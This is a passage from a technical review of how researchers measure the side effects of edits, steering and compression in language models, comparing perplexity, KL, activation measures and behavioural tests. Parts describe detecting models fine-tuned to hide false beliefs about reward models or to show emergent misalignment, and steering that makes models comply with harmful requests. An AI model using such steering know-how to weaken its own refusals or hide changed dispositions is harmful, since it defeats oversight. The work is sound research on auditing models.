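The reason lies in ROME's formula for the weight change:

$$\Delta = (v_\star - Wk_\star)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_\star)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_\star)^\top k_\star}$$

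$W$ is the weight matrix, $k_\star$ is the vector that enters it for the subject of the edit, and $v_\star$ is the output that would produce the new answer. $C$ summarises the vectors that enter $W$ on ordinary text. If the denominator is very small, the weight change is very large. For the China edit, both were about three orders of magnitude outside their normal range.

Other researchers have since published a fix to ROME's implementation, and when Benz and colleagues applied it, all the metrics returned to normal. This kind of collapse was therefore largely due to a bug, and anyone who knew about the bug could have detected the collapse from the size of the weight change, without running the model. Perplexity was useful because it revealed the collapse before anyone knew the cause. It is also useful beyond this bug, since fine-tuning and MEND badly damaged Llama 2 on ordinary edits.

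We can't tell from three hand-picked edits to a 2019 model how often the alarm works. In these cases the outcomes are easy to tell apart, because perplexity either rises 50-fold or hardly changes.

### Why smaller damage disappears in the average

Dutta and colleagues point out that perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the text's tokens. This makes it easy to calculate how much damage the average can hide.

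Suppose an edit damages one ability, and 1% of the tokens in a test text depend on it. If the edit makes each of those tokens ten times less likely, log perplexity rises by 0.01 × ln 10, or 0.023, which raises perplexity by 2.3%. If the edit also makes each of the other tokens 2.4% more likely, perplexity doesn't change. To raise perplexity by 15%, the same tenfold loss would have to affect about 6% of the tokens. A threshold of 1,000 is much looser. Even if every token became ten times less likely, Llama 2's perplexity would only rise from 37 to about 370.

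This problem is worst for anything rare, because common words make up most of any text. Yang and colleagues drew three quarters of their sentences from collections of web pages, in proportions meant to match typical language model training data. That makes the sample suitable for detecting general damage but poor for detecting damage to an uncommon ability.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved an extreme version of this for the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. Suppose a model can correctly copy a string of zeros of any length with near certainty. A long string of zeros that ends in a single one looks almost the same to the model, so it copies that string as all zeros and gets the last digit wrong. The loss on that digit is large but bounded, so the average loss over the string falls toward zero as the string gets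 longer, even though the copy is still wrong. The proof covers most transformers in common use, and it shows that such failures must exist but not that they are frequent. The same trend appeared, with some noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

Averaging isn't the only problem, because perplexity also mixes up how often a model is right with how confident it is. In a task with two possible answers, if a model is right a fraction $a$ of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of $1-\gamma$, then

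$$\ln \mathrm{PPL} = -a\ln(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\ln\gamma$$

A model that is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence has a perplexity of 1.65. One that is right 85% of the time with 97% confidence has a perplexity of 1.74, so the more accurate model scores worse. An edit can therefore change a model's perplexity by making it more or less confident, even if its answers stay the same.

### Similar perplexity, different damage

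Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024) provide some of the earliest evidence on edits in *Navigating the Dual Facets*. They made 100 ROME edits in a row to Llama 2 7B, at various layers, then tested it on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they measured perplexity by having a separate, unedited model score the text that the edited model wrote. After a single edit, perplexity was about 7.6.

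When the edits were at layer 25, perplexity reached 9,830, but the model still did very well on the benchmark questions. The benchmark counted only the first token of each answer, and the prompt included eight worked examples to imitate, so the model could pick the right letter and then write nonsense. Perplexity showed serious damage that the benchmark missed.

At lower perplexities, a small increase accompanied a large drop in accuracy. Edits at layer 20 left perplexity at 11.2 and CommonsenseQA accuracy at 46%, close to the unedited model's 50%. Edits at layer 5 left perplexity at 14.0, but accuracy fell to 19%, about what guessing among five options would give.

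Work on compression has more systematic comparisons. Compression isn't an edit in the sense used here, because it isn't meant to change the model's behaviour, but the same check is standard there. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested 27 compressed models on 429 rare English words, asking each model to use the word in sentences and, separately, to define it. Small, heavily compressed models often managed to use a word but failed to define it. One version of IBM's Granite with about a billion parameters answered that "dirge" was not a recognised word, yet wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe" when asked to use it.

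For nine sets of models, they also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text at each level of compression. At the heaviest level, about 2.6 bits per weight, perplexity had risen by almost the same proportion in two of the models:

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise | Definitions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.71 | 11.16 | 44.7% | 3.6% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 11.80 | 17.42 | 47.6% | 43.6% |

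The damage was twelve times larger in the Granite model. It was also selective, because the model's definitions of 100 common words got worse by only 12%, which could have been chance.

Perplexity did better on the broader question. Across the nine sets, the rank correlation between the rise in perplexity and the loss of definitions was 0.96. One compressed model that produced only digits and fragments had an unmistakable rise in perplexity, from 9.04 to 21,797. The two models in the table also differ in size and design, whereas someone checking an edit compares a model with itself, which is easier. But that person still has to decide what a 45% rise means, and in these data it could mean losing almost no rare words or nearly half of them.

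Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, held the model fixed. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways and tested it on financial tasks, some of which required classifying text and others calculating answers from reports and tables. The losses below are in points, relative to the uncompressed model, whose perplexity on Wikipedia text was 7.22:

| Compression method | Perplexity | Loss on classification | Loss on numerical questions |
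|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| RTN | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

On classification, perplexity ranked all six methods correctly. On numerical questions, it misplaced only GPTQ, ranking it second instead of fourth, and still correctly identified the two most harmful methods, both of which delete weights. It failed where the differences were small. GPTQ lost more than three times as many points as AWQ despite having slightly better perplexity. Ye and colleagues recommend testing the compressed model on the tasks it will actually do.

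### Trait edits that leave the model fluent

All these losses are of ability, the kind of change perplexity should be best at detecting. Changes in disposition are harder to detect, because a model can become more sycophantic or more reckless and still predict encyclopedia sentences just as well. Yang and colleagues did not take sentences from any collection of chatbot conversations, where such a change would show up.

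*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) compares methods for making models give fewer sexist answers, on the condition that perplexity rises by no more than 15%. Its weight edit brought the share of non-sexist answers from Llama-3.1-8B to 82.5%, while steering reached only 12.5%. Like the fixed KL budget for steering, this limit is a fair way to compare methods. But the result also shows that a model's answers on a sensitive subject can change greatly while perplexity stays within the limit. Perplexity doesn't depend on which changes the editor intended, so an unintended shift in some other disposition could also stay within it.

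Such a change can be small in the text itself. *HeadEdit* (2026) corrects sycophancy and excessive refusals by changing only the first token of a reply. In one example, the original Gemma correctly answers "Afghanistan" to a factual question, then switches to "Russia" when the user objects. The paper checks that the corrected replies are still well written by having the unedited model score everything after the first token. Perplexity stayed below 2.51 across four models and three behaviours. The paper notes that this score shows whether the rest of the reply is still probable under the original model, and doesn't separate fluency from changes in meaning. An edit that made a model give in to users more often could produce equally fluent text.

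## The case for measuring shifts in internal representations

An edit that makes a model give in to users more often can leave its text as fluent as before, so some researchers look for the change in the model's activations. Only the last layer's activations are converted into next-token probabilities, so activations in earlier layers can shift on text where the predictions barely change.

The best evidence for this approach is that researchers can often work out the subject of a model's fine-tuning from its activations on the first few words of unrelated web text. But the same experiments give reasons to doubt that the trace fine-tuning leaves in those activations measures how far an edit reaches.

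### Three ways to compare activations

Suppose both models run on the same $N$ texts. Let $h_{n,j}$ be the original model's activation at position $j$ of text $n$, at some chosen layer, and $h'_{n,j}$ the edited model's. The mean difference at position $j$ is

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\big(h'_{n,j} - h_{n,j}\big)$$

The average shift in the representations is a vector, so it has a direction as well as a length. Averaging removes whatever varies from text to text and keeps the change that the edit makes everywhere. Changes that point in opposite directions on different texts cancel out.

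Representation drift averages the lengths of the differences (their L2 norms) over all $T$ positions, so nothing cancels:

$$\mathrm{drift} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{n,j}\big\|h'_{n,j} - h_{n,j}\big\|$$

Drift counts every change but ignores its direction.

Similarity indices compare how the tokens are arranged relative to one another. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Put the original model's activations in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the edited model's in $Y$, and subtract the mean from each column. Then

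$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the arrangement is the same. It ignores any shift that all tokens share, any rotation of the whole arrangement and any uniform rescaling.

To see how much the choice matters, take four tokens whose activations have only two numbers each: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Here are three possible edits:

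| Edit | Length of mean difference | Drift | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add (0.5, 0) to every token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Add (0.5, 0) to the first and third tokens, subtract it from the others | 0 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Rotate everything by a quarter turn | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a poor choice for measuring edits. Steering adds the same vector to every token, so CKA stays at 1 at the layer where the steering acts, however strong it is. Researchers developed CKA to compare separately trained networks, whose internal coordinates need not line up. An edited model keeps the original's coordinates, so it makes sense to subtract one model's activations from the other's.

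### Reading a fine-tune from five tokens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned to have an odd belief or trait. Twenty had learned a false fact, such as bad advice on baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had trained on bad medical advice, extreme sports recommendations or risky financial advice, and showed emergent misalignment. Six were trained to play a guessing game in which they kept a word secret. The last had trained only on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model with a preference for cats, and it acquired the same preference. The base models had 1 to 32 billion parameters.

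For each fine-tuned model, researchers ran it and the original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and computed the mean difference in their middle-layer activations for each of the first five tokens. This takes little compute. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, the models don't have to process the rest of each text, because a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it.

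People can't read a vector of thousands of numbers directly, so the researchers translated it in two ways. The first, Patchscope, gives the model a prompt in which each word is followed by an arrow and the same word again, and inserts the vector at the last token. The model then tends to continue the pattern with a word for whatever the vector represents. The most likely words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for the cat-loving model, and "stocks", "options" and "investments" for the model trained on risky financial advice. At the most revealing of the five positions, an AI grader judged between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens relevant to the fine-tuning.

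The other method, steering, adds the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers a request. The test used 20 everyday requests and the greatest strength at which the answers still made sense. When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the finance model wrote about high-growth stocks, and one of the cake models wrote a baking method.

More recent work tries to describe the vectors in whole sentences. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) takes a system that puts activations into words and applies it to activation differences on neutral prompts. These prompts never mention the hidden behaviour, so they can't reveal it.

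### Grading an agent on the traces

Someone who already knows what a model was trained on can read too much into a list of words. Minder and colleagues therefore gave the translated vectors to a GPT-5-based AI agent that didn't know what any of the models had been trained on. The agent also saw one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 requests. It could then send a limited number of prompts to both models before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning.

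A smaller model that knew the truth graded each description from 1 to 5. A grade of 1 meant that nothing was right. For the false-fact models, a grade of 2 required the correct subject, such as cake baking, and higher grades required specific claims from the training documents, such as the oven temperature. Control agents saw only unsteered answers to the same requests, but some of them could send up to 50 prompts. These are the shares of the 33 models that reached each grade, averaged over five runs:

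| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With traces | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With traces | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without traces | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with traces and no prompts did much better than the one that could question both models 50 times. The paper's headline claim that traces make an agent over 30 times better at finding specific details is less solid, because that figure is a ratio with a denominator of only 1%. The advantage of having traces held up when Minder and colleagues replaced the agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and tried other graders.

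Results varied by model type. Control agents did very well on the word-guessing models, whose outputs include explicit statements that they are playing a game. The agent with no prompts reliably detected bad training data or abnormal behaviour in three of the six models with emergent misalignment, which matter most for safety.

In these tests the original model was a chatbot, and the two models differed only in the fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues also compared five of the false-fact fine-tunes, on two model families, with the base model, the version before chatbot training. The activation difference was much larger because it included all the chatbot training. The trace of the fine-tuning was fainter, but the agent's grades didn't change significantly.

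### Why the trace appears and what weakens it

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training sample is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by leaning toward cakes all the time. To test this, they removed the trace while the fine-tuned model ran:

$$\tilde h' = h' - \hat\delta\,\hat\delta^\top (h' - h)$$

Here $\hat\delta$ is the mean difference scaled to length one. The formula resets the activation to the original model's value along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. All three models tested then did worse on the fine-tuning data, so the trace had been helping there. On ordinary text, Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama model did better without the trace. Gemma 3 1B did slightly worse, but resetting unrelated directions hurt it about as much. So in two of the three models, the trace did small but real damage on neutral text, which is what a footprint is supposed to detect.

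Mixing one sample of ordinary text into the training data for every ten fine-tuning samples substantially weakened the trace, and with equal amounts no agent averaged above a grade of 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of ordinary text removed the trace almost entirely, but it also weakened the model's belief in the false facts. In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, the belief weakened much less. Using fewer fine-tuning samples also weakened both the trace and the belief.

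The trace was generally weaker at later positions in a text and weaker after broader training. Adapting a model to a whole professional domain left a partial trace, and ordinary chatbot training left little or none.

### Subject or reach

These results are the strongest evidence that neutral text carries information about an edit, but the information is mainly about the edit's subject. Chatbot training changes how a model responds to almost any message but leaves hardly any readable trace, while training on a single false story about cakes leaves one that is easy to read. Ranking the two edits by how readable their traces are would wrongly suggest that the cake story reaches further. The Qwen and Gemma results also suggest that readability is a poor measure of reach, because diluting the training data removed most of the trace but much less of the belief.

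The length of the mean difference might measure spillover better than its readability does, but Minder and colleagues didn't compare the length with the amount of spillover in each model. They wanted instead to warn other researchers that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training.

Some evidence suggests that the trace contains more than the subject of the training data. The cat-loving model's training data contained only numbers, but its trace was about cats, so the trace reflected a disposition that a reader of the data couldn't have found. In one example, the agent studying the finance model also reported spillover, saying that the model recommended extreme risks outside finance. But these are single cases, and the agent's report drew on steered answers, in which the trace had been amplified.

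It's also unclear whether anyone needs activations for this. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, get the same kind of information from the models' outputs. They compare logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\mathrm{edited}}(x) - \ell^v_{\mathrm{original}}(x)$$

Here $\ell^v(x)$ is the logit of token $v$ after text $x$. At each position, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. About 1,000 texts of 30 tokens are enough. This method found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every level of dilution tested, up to two samples of ordinary text for each fine-tuning sample. Agents given its tokens also earned higher grades.

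They also tried it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. A single pass over unrelated text turned up tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched a belief that recipes score better with chocolate. The results depended on the text, and text that is neutral for one hidden belief may be the only text that reveals another. Spanish or multilingual text turned up colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems turned up a belief about writing probabilities as odds.

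KL divergence computed on the same outputs could easily miss all this. Suppose an edit makes "cake" ten times more likely after the museum sentence, raising its probability from one in ten million to one in a million. The logit of "cake" rises by 2.3 relative to the other tokens, but KL is less than a millionth of a nat because the token was so unlikely before the edit.

### A weighted distance for steering

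Since drift at the steered layer ignores the direction of the push, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a distance that does depend on direction. Let $h$ be the activation before steering and $x$ the activation after it, both scaled to length one. They assume that each feature the model represents, such as a topic or a tone, corresponds to a direction $f$. Steering changes the activation's alignment with that feature by $f^\top(x-h)$. Collateral damage is the average square of this change over all the features that the steering isn't aimed at:

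$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f^\top(x-h))^2\big] = (x-h)^\top\,\Sigma\,(x-h), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[ff^\top]$$

Nobody can list all of a model's features, so $\Sigma$ is estimated from activations, as the average of $hh^\top$ over 100,000 tokens of web text. A push then counts for more in directions that the model uses heavily on such text. If typical activations are ten times as large along one direction as along another, a push along the first counts 100 times as much as an equally long push along the second, although drift is the same for both.

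The measure was tested on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which was steered at many strengths with two methods and scored on six benchmarks, including school mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. On every benchmark, the correlation between collateral damage and accuracy was stronger than −0.9. If this holds up elsewhere, the measure would be a low-compute substitute for running benchmarks.

The correlation is weaker evidence for the measure than it appears. Each data point was one method at one strength, and stronger steering generally raises the measure and lowers accuracy. Any measure that rises with strength, including plain drift, could therefore correlate strongly with accuracy in such a test. The correlation also comes from a single model.

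Another of their experiments is more informative about whether the weighting helps. They compared Slerp, a steering method that moves the activation by the shortest plain distance to a given alignment with the target direction, with their own method, COAST, which minimises the weighted distance instead. The steering was meant to make models comply with harmful requests. These are averages over all strengths, in percent:

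| Model | Compliance, Slerp | Compliance, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |

The two methods perform almost equally well, so the weighting made little practical difference. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that COAST sometimes does worse because its optimisation, which they ran for a single step, is only approximate.

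All six benchmarks measure accuracy, including TruthfulQA, which comes closest to measuring a disposition because it tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In the same experiments, COAST kept accuracy close to that of the unsteered models, yet it got Llama 3.1 8B to comply with about half of the harmful requests. That change was intended, but an unintended one of the same kind would affect accuracy just as little and could go undetected. Because $\Sigma$ comes from web text, it may also put little weight on directions that matter mainly in conversation, such as the tendency to refuse a request or agree with a user.

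### Shifts along a named trait

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach in *Persona Vectors*. They start from a named trait, such as sycophancy, and a description of it. An automated process generates prompts that bring the trait out and prompts that suppress it, and the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases gives the trait's direction, $\hat v$. To check a fine-tuned model, they measure how far its activations have shifted along that direction:

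$$s = \hat v^\top \bar\delta$$

They found that this number tracks how strongly the fine-tuned model shows the trait.

Shifts of length 0.5 all have the same drift, but their values of $s$ can range from −0.5 to 0.5. A positive value means more of the trait, a negative one means less, and zero means that the shift went in some unrelated direction. It seems to be the label that makes $s$ meaningful for a disposition, since the underlying vector is much like the one Minder and colleagues computed.

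Measuring a shift along a trait's direction requires someone to name the trait first. Once the directions are available, checking another trait takes one dot product instead of hundreds of generated answers. Researchers have similarly begun to predict spillover from activations.

### Why outputs and internals can disagree

An internal shift may not affect the output, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and almost ignore others. Minder and colleagues avoided random directions as a baseline because a random change may have almost no effect on what the model does next. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* deals with the problem by multiplying the mean difference by a matrix that estimates how a shift at that layer would change the last layer.

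An edit can also change the output without changing CKA, which ignores uniform rescaling. If an edit doubles every activation at the last layer, CKA stays at 1, but the logits double too. The museum probabilities would change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and KL would be 0.19 nats, seven times as large as for the original museum edit.

One might still hope that a KL close to zero on a wide range of text means that little has changed inside. At the last layer, the model's prediction has a simple form:

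$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the last-layer activation after text $x$, and $g(y)$ is a fixed vector for token $y$. If two models of this kind give identical probabilities everywhere, then under mild conditions their last-layer activations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch.

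Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that this no longer holds when the probabilities are only close. They construct two models whose activations no linear transformation can match, even though the KL between them is arbitrarily small. In the first model, all the token vectors $g(y)$ have the same length $\rho$, and each activation is closest in direction to the vector of its most likely token. The second model assigns the same vectors to different tokens and moves each activation to keep its angle to the vector of its most likely token. Both models therefore have the same most likely token for every text, but that token's vector has different neighbours in each model. As $\rho$ grows, both models put nearly all the probability on that token, so KL falls toward zero, while the activations stay as different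 as before.

The models predict the same top token but assign different probabilities to the unlikely ones, and those differences add little to KL. Suppose two models both give "spring" a probability of 0.999998. One gives "summer" 0.0000019 and "autumn" 0.0000001, and the other swaps those two values. The KL between them is about 0.000005 nats, about 5,000 times smaller than for the museum edit.

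Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replace KL with the distance between the two models' logits, after subtracting each model's average logit:

$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|u(x) - u'(x)\|^2$$

Here $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$ are the models' lists of logits after text $x$. By this measure, the models that disagree about the runners-up are 4.2 apart, and the museum edit moves the model by only 0.41, so the order reverses. They prove that a small logit distance does guarantee similar activations:

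$$m_{\mathrm{CCA}} \ge 1 - \frac{d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m}$$

The left side is the mean canonical correlation, an index that equals 1 when one set of activations is a linear transformation of the other. On the right, $m$ is the number of dimensions of the activations, and $\mu_m$ measures how much the logits vary in the direction where they vary least. The guarantee is weak if some direction of the activations hardly affects the logits.

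KL gives a guarantee too, but only if both models give every token at least some minimum probability $\tau$, which must be less than a third:

$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can't be more than 1 in 50,000, so the factor in front of KL is at least 23 million. A KL of 0.001 nats would guarantee only that the logit distance is below about 150, which is too loose to be useful. Real models give many tokens far lower probabilities, which makes the factor even larger. Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on $\tau$ is close to the best possible, so a better proof wouldn't tighten the bound enough to make it useful.

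They also found the effect in practice, by training student models to imitate a teacher by minimising either KL divergence or logit distance. On a simple synthetic task, both students matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9%, but the mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 for KL and 0.999 for logit distance. On pictures of birds, the KL students identified the species well, but a linear classifier could barely recover attributes such as crest colour from their activations, although the teacher's activations encoded them.

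These theorems cover only the last layer, and the experiments used image classifiers and small synthetic tasks. An edited language model starts from the original's weights, so its activations have much less freedom to differ from the original's than those of a student trained from scratch. The 2025 paper also found that wider networks tended to learn more similar representations, which suggests the problem may be milder in large models. A small KL can't rule out a large internal change, but neither paper shows how often an edit produces one.

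## The case for testing behaviour directly

KL divergence, perplexity and drift all measure the size of an edit, so two edits with opposite effects can get the same score. Suppose a model starts its reply to a borderline request with "Sure" half the time and "Sorry" the other half, then complies or refuses accordingly. One edit raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.6 and another cuts it to 0.4. Both have a KL of 0.020 nats and a total variation of 0.1, but the first makes the model more compliant and the second makes it less compliant, a difference that would be visible in the replies.

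People who favour behavioural tests argue that a real edit can raise or lower many dispositions at once, in a pattern that depends on which trait was edited. Research on compression hints that indirect measures can miss such changes. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that perplexity stays near its original level at settings where most models' alignment has already collapsed. The best evidence on edits comes from two large experiments, one on steering and one mainly on fine-tuning.

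### Steering one behaviour and scoring 67

Ong and colleagues measured 67 behaviours, from using analogies and asking clarifying questions to refusing borderline requests. They tested three models: Google's Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour they wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and one suppressing it, and used the average difference in activations as the steering vector. They kept a vector only if steering with it reliably changed the behaviour it was built for, which left 52, 52 and 47 vectors for the three models. Behaviours without a working vector still counted as possible side effects.

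The models answered 96 prompts, 16 from each of six groups: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, upset customers, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. Ong and colleagues chose such prompts because many of the behaviours don't appear on neutral text. For example, only requests that a model might refuse can show how readily it refuses.

For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths at which the answers stayed readable. They then sampled four answers per prompt at each of five evenly spaced strengths, some pushing toward the behaviour and some away from it. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, almost all on a scale from 1 to 4.

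They estimated the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ by fitting a straight line to the scores for each prompt $p$ and averaging the slopes:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{p=1}^{96}\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_p(\alpha, s_j)}{\mathrm{Var}_p(\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength and $s_j$ is the judge's score for behaviour $j$. The covariance and variance are taken over the 20 answers to prompt $p$, and their ratio is the slope of the line. The slopes $M_{ij}$ form the cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Multiplying a slope by the width of the strength range gives the total change in score, $\Delta_{ij}$. If strengths run from −0.02 to 0.02 and the score for caution rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.4, the slope is 10 and $\Delta$ is 0.4. Because the range covers steering in both directions, the change from the unsteered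 model is about half of $\Delta$.

To decide which entries were real, they compared each average slope with its variation across the 96 prompts, and corrected for testing thousands of pairs. These are the main results:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of these effects (Δ) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variation in size explained by the steered behaviour | 8% | 15% | 5% |
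| Variation in size explained by the measured behaviour | 45% | 34% | 49% |

The effects are usually modest, but some are large. In the smaller Gemma, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative, meaning unrequested suggestions and next steps, by 1.09 points. Steering toward initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering toward detecting harmful intent affected only 9. Two versions of the matrix, each built from a separate half of the prompts, had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.86, so the pattern is fairly stable.

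Random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength changed the scores by only about 0.007, roughly a thirtieth of the median significant side effect. This was a small control with one sampling seed, but it's a serious problem for drift as a measure of reach, because the random directions produced 7.5 times the usual drift at the steered layer and barely changed the scores.

An answer counted as readable only if its perplexity under the unsteered model rose by no more than 20% and it wasn't too repetitive. All these side effects appeared in text that passed this check, except for those from three vectors on the smaller Gemma that turned out to exceed their limits.

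### How much one number could capture

The last two rows of the table limit how much any scalar footprint can explain. A footprint gives one number per edit, so it can't explain more of the variation in side effects than knowing which edit was made, which explains 5% to 15% here. Most of the rest depends on which behaviour is measured, or on the particular pairing of edit and behaviour. Ong and colleagues pushed every vector as far as its answers stayed readable, which evens out the differences between vectors, so the limit would be higher for edits of very different strength.

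A single number does better if the aim is only to rank edits by their total side effects. Ong and colleagues tried a label-free one, $\|Wv\|$, where $v$ is the steering direction and $W$ is a matrix that estimates how a push at the steered layer appears a few layers later. It predicts drift at the later layer for a push of fixed length. They compared it with each vector's average side effect per unit of strength and found rank correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 on the three models. Part of that correlation arose because they had used lower strengths for disruptive vectors. With strength held constant, the correlations fell to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first was no longer statistically significant. They consider this correction too harsh, so the true values probably lie between the two sets.

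A single number could also capture some of the structure in the matrix. One pattern, in which answers become more elaborate or more terse, accounts for about 64% of the variance on all three models. Adjusting the scores for length didn't remove the pattern, so length alone doesn't explain it. But other factors explain about half of the significant side effects better than this pattern does, and it explains safety effects least well. On the two Gemma models, it accounts for about 70% of the squared size of all significant effects, but only 41% and 43% for four core safety behaviours. A number that mostly measured how elaborate the answers had become would miss much of the change in refusals.

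A single score can mislead even when it comes from behavioural tests. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of making Gemma 2 models express a concept, including prompting and fine-tuning, and averaged eleven kinds of side effect into one composite score. The composite generally rose as the intended effect got stronger, much as expected of a measure of reach. But the ranking of methods changed from one side effect to another, and weak steering sometimes improved scores it was not meant to change. Reversing the steering direction removed or reversed those gains. When side effects are averaged, such gains cancel losses elsewhere.

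### Forecasting from unsteered text

Side effects may depend on pairs of behaviours, but comparing the two steering vectors predicts those effects poorly. The comparison often uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On behaviours left out of the fit, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects. The best of several refinements reached 23%, and which refinement was best differed between models. Similarity to the refusal direction, a common safety check, had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusals.

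Similarity can't predict side effects well because it is the same in both directions, while side effects can differ. Steering the smaller Gemma toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs, and any symmetric measure gets one direction wrong for each of those pairs.

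Ong and colleagues therefore built a forecaster that treats the two behaviours differently. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from each unsteered model, recorded the activations at the steered layer and at a layer four or five further on, and had the judge score the answers. From these data they fitted two things:

- a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from the activations at the later layer;
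- the matrix $W$, which predicts activations at the later layer from those at the steered layer.

The forecast for steering $i$ and measuring $j$ is then

$$\hat M_{ij} = \langle W v_i, r_j\rangle$$

$W$ carries the push forward to the later layer, and the probe measures how much of behaviour $j$ the push contains. The forecast effect of steering toward A on B can differ from that of steering toward B on A, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let behaviour A have the steering vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, 0), and let B have (0, 1) for both. Suppose $W$ turns A's vector into (0.8, 0.6) and B's into (−0.5, 1). The forecast is that steering toward A raises B by 0.6 and steering toward B lowers A by 0.5, whereas the cosine between the two steering vectors is 0 in both cases.

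The forecaster's strongest tenth of predictions had the right sign 68% to 78% of the time on behaviours whose measured effects it had never seen, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Plain cosine similarity was a stronger baseline. It got 66% to 75% of signs right among its own strongest predictions, and the difference between the two methods wasn't statistically significant on any model. The forecaster's clearer advantages are that it can score behaviours that have no working steering vector, and that it ranks a vector's side effects better. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39 for a newly steered behaviour, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine. Measurement noise would allow a correlation of 0.83 to 0.91, so most of the pattern is still unpredicted.

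It is a poor guide to how much each behaviour moves. Of the five behaviours it ranked as most affected, 25% to 34% were among the most affected tenth. Picking the behaviours that move most regardless of what is steered did better, at 42% to 54%, although this requires the measured matrix. Some behaviours are easy to move, and the particular edit mainly determines the direction.

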